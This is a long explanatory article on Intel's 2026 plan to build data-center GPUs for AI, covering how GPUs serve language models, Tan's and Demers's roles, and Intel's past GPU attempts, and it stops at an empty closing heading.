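# Intel's plan to make GPUs for AI: Lip-Bu Tan's February 2026 announcement and what followed

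## What is a GPU, and why does AI need so many?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. AI companies now buy them by the hundred thousand, mostly from the American firm Nvidia, to create and run their models. Intel, which built its business on a different chip, the central processing unit (CPU), wants part of that market. It had already sold other GPUs for years when its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that it would make GPUs for data centers, the buildings full of computers where most AI runs.

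### CPUs and GPUs

A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs. Each step in a program may depend on the one before, so CPUs are designed to finish each sequence of instructions quickly. According to NVIDIA's programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of threads (separate sequences of operations) at once, while a GPU runs thousands. Each GPU thread is slower, but the GPU gets far more done in total if the work can be split into that many pieces. A GPU therefore devotes more of its circuitry to arithmetic than a CPU does, and less to storing data close at hand and controlling the order of instructions.

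AI work is unusually easy to split into parts because most of it is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices produces a new grid, and each entry in it comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The numbers in the row and column are multiplied in pairs, and the products are added up. For example, the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 4) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Repeating this for every pairing of a row with a column fills the new grid.

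When two grids of numbers are multiplied, no entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could calculate them all at once. For two grids of 4,096 by 4,096, a size typical of language models, the result has nearly 17 million entries and takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. A GPU cuts the result into rectangular tiles, as Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes, and works on many tiles in parallel. Drawing a picture is similar, since a chip can calculate most pixels separately. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people use its GPUs for any kind of calculation, and AI became the largest use.

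A GPU still needs a CPU. The CPU runs the main program, handles the complicated logic, and hands the parallel work to the GPU, according to documentation from the software company Modular. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, have given CPUs more to do. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that agents were pushing data centers toward a higher concentration of CPUs.

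An accelerator is a chip that takes over heavy calculation from the CPU. GPUs are the most common kind, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit is another. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators.

### Training and inference

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This occupies many chips for weeks. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. The weights stay fixed and each request takes far less calculation than training, but requests arrive constantly and users expect a reply within seconds.

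Training and inference both need many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 2.2 million. The H100 is an older Nvidia GPU that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The estimate is about 17 times the figure for two years earlier. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to inference for around a billion users.

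The rest of the industry has grown at a similar pace. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. In September 2026, Morales (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the new GPUs would bring SpaceXAI's total to close to 1.44 million once running.

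### How a language model writes an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs, one after another.

In the first run, which engineers call prefill, the whole prompt is already available, so the GPU can process all its tokens together, as one large matrix multiplied by the matrices of weights. The GPU uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, and its calculating speed limits how fast prefill runs.

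The next phase, decode, produces the reply. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the GPU can work on only one at a time for a given user. It now multiplies the weight matrices by a single column of numbers. It must still read all the weights from memory, but it uses each one only once per token.

A simple formula gives the shortest time that a step can take:

time = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (calculations ÷ calculating speed)

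Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives Nvidia's B200 GPU a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes (GB) per second and a computing speed of 2.25 petaflops (PFLOPS), or 2.25 million billion calculations per second. Meta's Llama 3 70B model has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 GB at two bytes each. The B200 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them all, but only about 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, which is a multiplication and an addition per weight.

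The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would double that limit, but doubling its calculating speed would not change it.

Companies that serve models partly solve this problem by batching, which means handling many users' requests in the same step. The GPU reads the weights once and produces one token for each user. With 50 users, it can produce almost 50 times as many tokens, and each user waits only a little longer.

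What limits batching is the KV cache, the model's working memory of a conversation. For every token, each layer of the model calculates two sets of numbers, the keys and values, which it needs again for all later tokens. Since these never change, the system stores them instead of calculating them afresh at every step. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache in bytes, at 16-bit precision, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

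where the heads are parallel units within a layer. The first 2 stands for keys and values, the last for the two bytes that each number takes up. Llama 3 70B needs 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000, roughly the length of a novel. Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B adds about half a megabyte with every token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026).

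Every user has a separate cache, and the GPU has to read all of it for each new token, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache data it reads. The caches for four users with 128,000-token conversations would take up about 172 GB, more than the model's weights. Memory capacity therefore limits how many people a GPU can serve and how long their conversations can get. If the weights and caches do not fit on one GPU, the operator has to spread them over several, which must then exchange data at every step.

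Calculating speed still matters for training, long prompts and large batches, but a chip's advertised petaflops are a poor guide to how fast it will generate text. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a 2026 paper by Google engineers Ma and Patterson, notes that chipmakers have usually derived their inference products from training systems, with fewer chips or less memory. It argues that this approach suits prefill, which resembles training, but makes decode inefficient. Many data centers now run the two phases on different machines.

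### Memory and number formats

The leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of up to 16 memory chips. Manufacturers place several stacks right next to the processor and link them to it with thousands of connections. A single stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, holds 48 GB and delivers about 1,640 GB per second, according to a comparison by Ma and Patterson.

LPDDR is the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. Three LPDDR5 modules match that HBM4 stack in capacity, but together deliver only about 150 GB per second, less than a tenth of the stack's bandwidth. They also use less power, 9 watts compared with 40. Intel chose a faster version, LPDDR5X, for Crescent Island, its new data-center GPU for inference.

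The case for cheaper memory rests on price and supply. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of DDR4, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, though Ma and Patterson expect the long-term trends to hold. HBM has also been scarce since 2025, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027.

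Another way to reduce the load on memory is to store each number in fewer bits. Models have commonly stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. The FP8 format uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4 (FP stands for floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation). Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 GB to 70 GB in FP8 and to about 35 GB in FP4, and the time to read it shrinks in proportion. Chips with circuits for these formats can also do more calculations per second.

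Using fewer bits makes each number less precise. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so the software groups the weights and stores a scaling factor for each group, which takes a little extra space. Patel and Singh report that good methods can reduce weights to three or four bits with very little loss of accuracy. Shrinking the intermediate results is harder, because a few of them are often around a hundred times larger than the rest. Speed figures for AI chips mean little unless the number format is stated, because the same chip usually has a much higher figure for FP4 than for FP8.

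### How chips are made

Making a chip starts with design, in which engineers use specialized software to lay out billions of tiny switches called transistors. Nvidia designs its GPUs but leaves the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips for others, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan. Intel has its own factories. The factory builds up the circuits layer by layer on a round slice of silicon, the wafer, and cuts it into individual chips, or dies. Each new generation of the manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area or makes them use less power; 18A is Intel's newest in volume production. A new process usually produces many faulty dies at first, so its yield, the share of dies that work, is low. Large dies have lower yields because each defect can ruin a larger part of the wafer. Twenty defects can ruin a third of the dies on a wafer that holds 60, but only about 3% on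 a wafer that holds 600. The last step is packaging, which connects the dies to one another and to the rest of the computer. This is difficult for an AI chip with HBM, because the processor and memory stacks have to sit side by side in one package. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM limited the production of AI chips in 2025 more than the processor dies did.

### Intel and Lip-Bu Tan

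Intel is one of the few companies that both design and manufacture advanced chips. Its main products are CPUs for PCs and Xeon CPUs for servers. Its manufacturing arm, Intel Foundry, makes most of these CPUs and is looking for outside customers.

Tan became Intel's chief executive on March 18, 2025, three months after the company ousted his predecessor, Pat Gelsinger. He had sat on Intel's board until August 2024. From 2009 to 2021 he ran Cadence Design Systems. All the major chip designers, including Intel, use Cadence's software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel finally gets a new CEO* (2025). Intel (2025) said when it announced his appointment that Cadence more than doubled its revenue in those years. Tan studied physics and nuclear engineering, and has also long been a technology investor. He was still running Intel in early December 2026, when *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*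 (Peddie, 2026) reported that he hoped for an entirely new type of processor over the next 10 to 15 years.

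## What did Tan say on February 3, 2026?

On February 3, 2026, Tan said at Cisco's second annual AI Summit in San Francisco that Intel would build GPUs and that he had just hired a chief GPU architect. In an interview at the event, he told Reuters that the GPUs were meant for data centers and that Intel would work with customers before defining them.

### The conversation on stage

Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, interviewed Tan in Cisco's *Silicon & AI* session. Seeking Alpha's *Intel Corporation (INTC) Presents at Second Annual AI Summit Transcript* opens with Patel saying he has never become friends with anyone so quickly, then asking Tan to describe the state of Intel. Tan talked at length about Intel's factories, including the coming 14A process, and about the shortage of memory chips. According to Converge Digest's *Cisco AI Summit* (2026), he also discussed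 cooling, power, optical connections and the software that manages large clusters of chips.

Right after Tan described Intel's progress in manufacturing, Patel asked, "does Intel build GPUs in the future?" Tan answered "Yes" and added, "I just hired the Chief GPU architect." HotHardware's *Intel Commits To Future GPU Releases With Latest Hire* quotes the exchange from Seeking Alpha's transcript.

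Tan said that the architect was very good and had taken some persuading. Tan had told him that GPUs were very important, as well as CPUs, because different kinds of work need different chips. Tan added that he was "not hung up with just Xeon" and would also embrace RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. Intel's own CPUs use a different standard, x86.

Patel then summarized the plan. He said Intel would build CPUs and GPUs and have its own foundry to make them. It would also open that foundry to other companies and work with other GPU makers. Tan replied, "That's right."

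HotHardware took this reply as a commitment to make Intel's GPUs in Intel's own factories, as did Zuhair in *Intel Shows No Signs of Leaving the GPU Business*. The reply is weak evidence of a manufacturing plan, because Patel had put several claims into one long sentence and Tan agreed to all of them at once without naming a chip, a process or a year. Zuhair also places the remark about the new architect in this second answer, while PC Gamer's *Intel CEO commits to building new GPUs* places it directly after the "Yes" to Patel's first question.

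Constellation Insights' *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption* (2026) summed up Tan's strategy as working with other GPU makers while competing with them. The idea was not new for Intel, which was already developing a custom Xeon that would connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia had also recently invested $5 billion in Intel.

GPUs took up little of the session. Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap* lists three takeaways, none of which mentions GPUs: Intel's growing capacity to make chips; the memory, cooling, connections and software that AI needs besides fast chips; and the case for American investment in research and open-source technology.

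### The Reuters interview

Tan was more specific when he spoke to Reuters on the sidelines. Dastin and Nellis report in *Intel CEO says company will make GPUs, popularized by Nvidia* that the GPU effort would target data centers. "It's tied in with the data center," Tan told them. Kevork Kechichian, the executive vice president in charge of Intel's data-center chips, oversees the effort, and the new architect reports to him.

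Tan also described how Intel would decide what to build: "We're working with customers, and will then define what the customer needs." This suggests that at least part of the plan had no fixed design yet. He was presumably talking about later chips, since Intel had already announced Crescent Island in October 2025. PC Gamer expected a GPU developed entirely under the new architect to take until about the end of the decade.

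Tan also said on stage that "a couple of customers are engaging heavily" with Intel Foundry. These were companies that might pay Intel to manufacture their own chips, and Tan told Reuters that they were interested in 14A. He said Intel can't plan factory capacity until such a customer specifies which product it wants made and in what volume. Nothing in his remarks suggests that these companies had agreed to buy Intel's GPUs.

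Dastin and Nellis also report that Tan said he was "shocked" to learn, during a recent hiring drive, that the Chinese company Huawei had recruited about 100 first-rate chip designers, even though American rules restrict its access to the industry's design software. When he asked some of them why they had gone there, they told him they could manage without the best tools, including those from Cadence, the company Tan used to run. He thought Huawei was only slightly behind and could leap ahead if American companies were careless.

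### Eric Demers

Tan did not name his new chief architect on stage, according to a CNBC report that Nenni reposted on a chip industry forum (*Intel is moving into GPUs and has hired a chief architect*). Reuters identified the architect as Eric Demers (which it spelled "Demmers"), a longtime GPU designer who had come from Qualcomm, the American phone chip maker.

Intel's hiring of Eric Demers had been public for more than two weeks when Tan spoke. CRN's *Intel Hires Qualcomm Executive To Lead GPU Engineering For Data Centers* reported it on January 16, a date given in Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) hires Qualcomm (QCOM) executive to lead GPU engineering* (2026). Demers told CRN in a private message that he would start at Intel the following week as a senior vice president, leading GPU engineering with a focus on AI. An Intel spokesperson declined to comment. Reuters says Demers confirmed the move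 on LinkedIn after CRN's report, but CRN says he had announced it there earlier the same day. TrendForce's *Intel Recruits Qualcomm and AMD GPU Veteran Eric Demers* (2026) says his LinkedIn post gave his title as senior vice president of GPU architecture. If he started as planned, he had been at Intel for about two weeks by February 3.

Demers has designed GPUs for most of his career. He worked at several smaller chip firms, including the graphics pioneer Silicon Graphics, before joining ATI in 2000. There he helped engineer the Radeon 9700 Pro, which HotHardware describes as the first ATI card to seriously challenge Nvidia. AMD, Intel's main rival in CPUs, bought ATI in 2006, and Demers became chief technology officer of AMD's graphics division.

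Demers moved to Qualcomm in 2012 and stayed for nearly 14 years. Qualcomm had earlier bought ATI's mobile graphics technology, and the name of its GPUs, Adreno, is an anagram of Radeon. He was responsible for Adreno hardware in phones, PCs, cars and virtual-reality headsets. In his last months there, he promoted the version for the Snapdragon X2, a chip for Windows PCs.

None of the Adreno products that CRN lists is a data-center chip, so Intel was asking Demers to work in a different market. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, thought his experience would carry over. Sag told CRN that much of Qualcomm's recent GPU design was already aimed at running AI faster and more efficiently. He also called the hire "bigger than people realize," because few people can design a GPU architecture from the ground up, as Demers can. An architecture is the basic plan of a chip, which sets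 what its arithmetic units can do, how they share memory, and how work reaches them. A company normally uses one architecture for a family of products, so the person in charge of it can affect several years of chips.

### What Tan had told investors in January

In 2025 Tan set up an independent AI Group under Sachin Katti. Katti left for OpenAI in November, and Tan then took charge of the group himself.

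On January 22, 2026, while presenting Intel's results for the last quarter of 2025, Tan told investors that he had brought the data-center and AI businesses together under Kechichian (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). He wanted "tight coordination across CPUs, GPUs and platform strategy" because he believed Intel's server and accelerator plans had to advance together. The reporting line that Tan described to Reuters followed from this decision and put Demers in the organization that sells Xeon CPUs. A separate AI division might have competed with Xeon for money and engineers.

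Tan also said on January 22 that Intel had spent several quarters developing a broader accelerator strategy, which it planned to "refine in the coming months." The strategy would include ways to combine Intel's CPUs with two kinds of accelerator circuits. Fixed-function circuits perform one task very efficiently, while programmable ones, such as those in a GPU, can run many different tasks. Tan wanted to concentrate on newer uses of AI: models that reason at length before answering, agents, robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and large-scale inference.

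GPUs were only one part of these plans. Tan listed them among the many kinds of chips that AI would require, along with CPUs and custom chips designed for a single customer. He promised significantly more attention and money for the custom chips, but not for GPUs. His answer to Patel twelve days later was much plainer. PC Gamer considered it his clearest commitment to GPUs since he took over Intel, but it did not change the January plan. CRN's *How Intel’s AI Chip Strategy Is Coming Into Shape* later described a strategy of using GPUs together with other processors for inference and agents, much as Tan had outlined to investors.

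### Missing details

No report of the session or the interview gives a product name, release date, price, budget or customer for the GPUs. Intel had already publicly named two data-center chips, Crescent Island and its planned successor, Jaguar Shores. Reporters mentioned both as background, but none quoted Tan on either. His prepared remarks of January 22 do not mention either chip.

In January, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, gave a target of $16 billion for the whole company's operating expenses in 2026, with no separate figure for GPUs. Outsiders could not tell from this whether Tan planned to spend much more on GPUs or had only put a new person in charge of existing work.

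It was also unclear whether "GPUs" included graphics cards for games. Patel asked about GPUs without specifying a type, and Tan answered "Yes" without specifying one either. PC Gamer and HotHardware concluded from the setting that he mainly meant AI, and the Reuters interview supports that reading. TechSpot added that Intel had recently confirmed it was prioritizing business products over consumer chips. That makes a large investment in gaming cards less likely, but Tan did not rule one out.

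### A new business or an old one?

News outlets disagreed about what Intel had announced, and many reported that it was entering a new market. CNBC's headline described Intel as "moving into GPUs," and Asianet Newsable wrote that the company "is entering" the GPU market. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Intel to Build GPUs as It Pushes Deeper Into AI Hardware* said that Intel planned to start producing GPUs and called this a strategic expansion beyond CPUs. Reuters's headline was more careful, saying that Intel "will make GPUs," but a reader could easily conclude that Intel had never made any.

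Publications for PC enthusiasts mostly reported that Intel was staying in a business it already had. TweakTown (*Intel CEO says the company is committed to GPUs*), Gamereactor (*Intel is not out of the GPU game, according to CEO*) and Zuhair all put this in their headlines. Their readers had reason to wonder whether Intel would stay. One day before its article on Tan's remarks, PC Gamer had reported claims that Intel had dropped the Arc B770, a gaming card that many people were waiting for. HotHardware recalled that skeptics had been predicting the end of Intel's graphics project since before its first Arc cards went on sale.

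The enthusiasts' version fits the facts better. Zuhair notes that Intel had released new graphics cards at the end of 2024 and versions for professional use in the second half of 2025. Intel had also announced Crescent Island four months before the summit. ITPro's *Will Intel's GPU-making gambit pay off?* points out that Intel had been improving its consumer GPUs for years, although the headline suggests a fresh start. Patel asked only about the future, and a company that already makes GPUs could also answer yes. According to Converge Digest's summary of the session, Tan said that Intel will "continue to develop" both CPUs and GPUs.

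Reports that Intel is entering the GPU market make more sense if they refer only to data-center GPUs for AI, where HotHardware judged that Intel did not have a strong position. Even there, Intel had made earlier attempts. CRN wrote in January that the company had struggled for more than a decade to find a successful accelerator strategy, and described the hiring of Demers as part of its "latest push." By then Intel had already promised to release a new data-center GPU every year.

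Small investors do not seem to have treated the remarks as a turning point. Asianet Newsable reported that the mood about Intel on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, had been neutral over the previous 24 hours, with few messages. Intel's share price had risen more than 151% in the year before the summit, during which the American government, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Nvidia all invested in it. CNBC attributed the rally to growing optimism about Intel's foundry business.

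## What GPUs had Intel made before, and how did they fare?

Intel has sold graphics chips since 1983. By 2020 it was shipping more GPUs than all its competitors combined, according to Peddie's *Famous Graphics Chips* (2020), but nearly all were small GPUs built into PC chips. Intel has done much worse with separate GPUs, which have their own memory and usually come on a card. It canceled several before they went on sale, and those it sold took little business from Nvidia.

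### The i740 and built-in graphics

The i740, released in 1998, was a 3D graphics chip for PCs that grew out of flight simulator technology from the defense company Lockheed Martin. Intel wanted it to popularize AGP, a new connection between the graphics card and the rest of the PC. Other cards kept textures, the images wrapped around objects in a 3D scene, in their own memory. The i740 fetched them over AGP from the PC's main memory, which was much slower, as Peddie explains in *Famous Graphics chips* (2019). The chip could not match cards from Nvidia, ATI or 3dfx, and it worked badly with other companies' motherboard chips. According to Raspberry Pi's *Remembering Intel 740*, owners of this cheap card really needed an expensive Intel processor and motherboard.

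Intel's existing customers helped it ship about 4 million i740s, roughly 4% of the market, but it had to cut the price to do so. The official price for bulk orders was $28, while wholesalers in Taiwan sold the chip for $7 to $18, and competitors complained. Motherboard makers said they could get Intel's Pentium II processors more easily if they also bought i740s. Intel closed the project in late 1999.

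That same year Intel put a simple GPU into the i810, a chipset that linked the processor to memory and other parts of the PC. About ten years later it moved the GPU into the processor package. Built-in GPUs share the PC's main memory and add little to its cost, so most PCs with an Intel processor have one, even if the owner also buys a graphics card. This made Intel the largest GPU supplier by number of units. Work on built-in GPUs also kept a team of graphics engineers employed through the years when Intel sold no separate GPU.

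### Larrabee and Xeon Phi

In the mid-2000s, PC makers were spending more of their chip budgets on GPUs and less on CPUs. Intel responded with Larrabee, a GPU made of dozens of small x86 CPU cores. According to Peddie's *Intel's Fourth Graphics Attempt* (2022), work began in 2005, and in 2007 Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, promised to release it in 2010 to compete with the best cards from Nvidia and AMD.

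Each Larrabee core could perform the same operation on 16 numbers at once, which suits graphics. An ordinary GPU has fixed circuits for steps that every picture needs, such as rasterization, or working out which pixels each triangle in a scene covers. Larrabee had dedicated circuits for textures but did rasterization and most other steps in software. Programmers could therefore change how the chip drew pictures, or use familiar x86 tools to run scientific calculations on the same cores.

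In November 2009 Intel showed Larrabee multiplying matrices at one teraflop. AnandTech noted that this was close to the theoretical maximum of chips Nvidia and AMD already sold, but Larrabee would have to compete with their successors. On December 4 Intel canceled the retail launch because the hardware and software were late. Until then it had insisted the project was on schedule, according to *Intel Shelves Larrabee as a GPU Project*.

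Tom Piazza, who worked on Intel's graphics, gave a fuller explanation in September 2010. PC Perspective's *Intel admits Larabee was 'impractical' and power hungry* (2010) quotes him as saying that it was "impractical to try to do all the functions in software" and that Larrabee had performed poorly for the power it used. He added that a fixed rasterizer takes up so little of a chip that there is no reason to make it programmable. After a talk by Tom Forsyth, one of Larrabee's architects, the blog The Perils of Parallel (2010) attributed the failure to memory bandwidth and, most likely, the cost of software.

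Pat Gelsinger, who had backed Larrabee before he first left Intel, thought the company gave up too early. In a 2019 interview he said Nvidia would be "a fourth the size" if Intel had persisted. The Chip Letter's *Intel's Larabee Legacy* contrasts this with the view of software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who called Larrabee an unusable disaster and said Intel lacked the software skills and a record of success outside x86.

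Intel kept developing the design, but for supercomputers. Forsyth recalled that the first boards for scientific users had the same chip as the graphics card and physically lacked only the monitor connector. Intel sold the next generation as Xeon Phi from 2012. China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, had 48,000 of them.

The 2016 version, Knights Landing, had up to 72 cores and 16 GB of fast memory in the same package. Its planned successor, Knights Hill, was to use Intel's 10-nanometer manufacturing process and power Aurora, a 180-petaflop supercomputer due in 2018 at Argonne National Laboratory. The process ran years late. Intel dropped Knights Hill in November 2017, as Feldman reported in *Intel Dumps Knights Hill, Future of Xeon Phi Product Line Uncertain* (2017). The US Department of Energy had already renegotiated the Aurora contract to require more than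 one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) in 2021.

The Next Platform blamed the 10-nanometer delay for the end of the whole Xeon Phi line, because the delay had upset Intel's costs and its plans for other processors. Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2019) gives only one reason, that demand had shifted to other Intel products, and sets July 31, 2020 as the last shipping date. Some of Xeon Phi's technology survived in ordinary Xeon CPUs, including its wide arithmetic units and the mesh connecting its cores.

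Intel kept developing Larrabee's ideas for about a decade after it cancelled the graphics card, and still had no strong AI chip at the end. This counts against Gelsinger's claim but doesn't fully test it, because Intel aimed Xeon Phi mainly at scientific users. Only Knights Mill, a late variant, had extra circuits for AI.

### Xe and Arctic Sound

In November 2017 Intel hired Raja Koduri, the head of AMD's graphics group, and in June 2018 it confirmed that it would sell separate GPUs again. It planned to use a new architecture, Xe, for everything from thin laptops to supercomputers. Peddie wrote in 2020 that this was good in theory but "almost impossible to do," because GPUs for such different uses would have little in common except their basic arithmetic units. The first of the new GPUs, Iris Xe Max, appeared in a few laptops in late 2020. It had 4 GB of low-power memory and was only modestly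 better than the graphics built into Intel's processors.

Intel planned Arctic Sound as its main Xe GPU for servers. It designed the GPU to use one, two or four tiles, which are dies joined in one package, so that a single design could serve customers with very different needs. Intel demonstrated it at up to 42 teraflops, and in November 2020 said selected customers had samples.

On October 28, 2021, Koduri wrote on Twitter that Intel did not plan to sell Arctic Sound. He said it had "evolved" into two other branches of Xe, one for games and one for supercomputers. Intel's programmers had still used the finished chips to write software for Aurora.

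Koduri did not say what was wrong with Arctic Sound. Smith, in *Intel Cans Xe-HP Server GPU Products, Shifts Focus To Xe-HPC and Xe-HPG* (2021), wondered whether it was too late or too slow to compete with AMD and Nvidia. He also noted that it was the only high-performance Xe chip Intel planned to make in its own factories. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's long-lost data center prototype 'Arctic Sound' Xe-HP multi-tile GPU surfaces* (2026) says it was too expensive to produce. These reasons could all be true, but Intel has not confirmed any of them. Intel instead used the gaming branch of Xe for a smaller server product, the Data Center GPU Flex series.

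### Ponte Vecchio and Aurora

Ponte Vecchio was the supercomputer branch of Xe and the GPU for the new Aurora. Each Ponte Vecchio GPU had 47 pieces of silicon and more than 100 billion transistors, according to Peddie in *The long, windy trail of Intel GPUs*. Intel had planned to make the main computing tiles on its own 7-nanometer process, but in July 2020 it announced that the process was also late, and TSMC made them instead. Intel then had to stack and join all the pieces, and a single bad connection could ruin an expensive package.

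Aurora missed its 2021 date. Intel and its partner Hewlett Packard Enterprise finished installing its computing hardware in June 2023. It has 10,624 nodes, each with six GPUs and two Xeon CPUs, for a total of 63,744 GPUs. In November 2023, about half of the system reached 585 petaflops on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a huge set of equations. TechSpot reported in May 2024 that Aurora had reached 1.012 exaflops on the same test with 9,234 nodes running.

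This met the target of one exaflop, but Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD GPUs, had passed that mark two years earlier. Argonne spent much of 2024 validating Aurora with its partners. The system had been due in 2018, but Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025 (insideHPC, *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, 2025).

In June 2026 Aurora was fourth on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, still with 1.012 exaflops. Frontier and El Capitan, which both use AMD chips, had 1.353 and 1.809 exaflops. Aurora used about 55,000 GPUs for its result, while Frontier has only about 38,000.

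Aurora was further behind on HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists it at 5.6 petaflops, compared with 14.05 for Frontier and 17.41 for El Capitan. These tests measure whole machines, including their networks and software, so they do not show how good the GPU is on its own. They also use 64-bit numbers, which are important in science but hardly matter for language models.

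Intel sold Ponte Vecchio to other customers as the Data Center GPU Max. It began to withdraw the chip in May 2024, the same month that Aurora passed one exaflop. Peddie blames the chip's late arrival and the difficulty of making it. By the time Intel could ship it in volume, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, already dominated data centers.

### Nervana and Gaudi

Intel also bought companies that designed specialized AI accelerators. In 2016 it acquired the American startup Nervana Systems for a reported $350 million or more. Nervana's founders had built their design around matrix multiplication, without the graphics circuits of a GPU. Intel also planned Knights Crest, a chip combining Xeon and Nervana technology, which Feldman expected around 2020, but it never went on sale.

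Intel presented Nervana's first commercial products in November 2019. A month later it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli startup whose chips did the same work. Early in 2020 Intel dropped Nervana's line in favor of Habana's, and customers who had prepared software for Nervana chips had to start again.

Habana's main product was Gaudi, an accelerator with large matrix units and smaller programmable processors. Its built-in Ethernet ports let data centers link many chips with ordinary network equipment. TSMC manufactured it. In 2024, Intel promoted the third generation, Gaudi 3, as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's H100 and forecast that Gaudi sales would exceed $500 million that year.

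Intel withdrew the forecast on October 31, 2024. According to Reuters' *A year on, Intel's touted AI-chip deals have fallen short* (2024), Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, attributed the slow sales partly to Gaudi's software and the switch from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3. Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets* reports that he still expected the chip to save customers money over its lifetime. Intel's target had been small even compared with the more than $5 billion that AMD, a distant second to Nvidia, expected from AI GPUs that year.

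### Rialto Bridge and Falcon Shores

Intel planned to follow Ponte Vecchio with Rialto Bridge, an improved version due to reach selected customers in mid-2023. Falcon Shores would come next, in 2024, and combine CPU and GPU tiles in one package. In March 2023, less than a year after presenting Rialto Bridge, Intel canceled it and moved Falcon Shores to 2025. Kowatek's *Intel Scraps Rialto Bridge GPU, Next Server GPU Will Be Falcon Shores* gives the official reason as improving customers' return on investment. Intel also canceled the next Flex GPU, Lancaster Sound, at the same time.

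Two months later Intel removed the CPU from Falcon Shores and made it a pure GPU. It also planned to use the chip as the successor to Gaudi 3, which would have merged its two lines of AI hardware. On January 30, 2025, Michelle Johnston Holthaus, one of two interim chief executives after Gelsinger's departure, said that Intel would not sell Falcon Shores and would keep it as an internal test chip.

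Holthaus cited "industry feedback," according to Fortune's *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025), and told customers to wait for Jaguar Shores. She did not say whether the feedback concerned the chip's speed, software or timing. Intel had now canceled both announced successors to Ponte Vecchio, and Gaudi 3 was its main AI accelerator for data centers.

### Arc graphics cards

Arc is the gaming branch of Xe. In 2021 Intel aimed to launch it in the first quarter of 2022. The first laptop versions came out at the end of March, but the fastest desktop card, the A770, didn't arrive until October, at $329. TSMC made the chips. Many older games ran badly on the first cards because Intel's drivers, the software that translates a game's commands for the GPU, were immature. Later updates improved the drivers considerably.

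The second generation started with the $249 B580 in December 2024 and the slightly slower B570 in January 2025. Both were inexpensive. Buyers who wanted a faster Intel card had to wait for the B770, which would have used a larger chip.

The reports in early 2026 that Intel had dropped the B770 all came from anonymous sources. Windows Report's *Intel May Quietly Shelve Arc B770 Over Costs and VRAM Pricing* says that the chip was at a mature stage and that Intel dropped the card because it did not expect to earn enough from it. AI companies' demand for memory had raised its price, and PC Gamer's *Intel's Arc B770 gaming graphics card claimed to be dead* argues that, as a result, nobody could launch a sensibly priced 16 GB card any more. Intel had not confirmed the cancellation by June 2026, when TechSpot reported that the company denied Arc desktop GPUs were going away.

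Intel appears to have used the same chip in the Arc Pro B70, a workstation card released in March 2026. The card has 32 GB of memory and can run AI models locally. According to TweakTown's *Intel Arc B770, aka Big Battlemage, has reportedly been canceled*, Intel chose it over the gaming card. Professional users will pay more for memory than gamers will, so high memory prices hurt such a product less. Peddie writes that Intel reportedly canceled its next generation of gaming cards in April 2026 but kept the design for PC processors and Crescent Island.

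### Which explanations fit?

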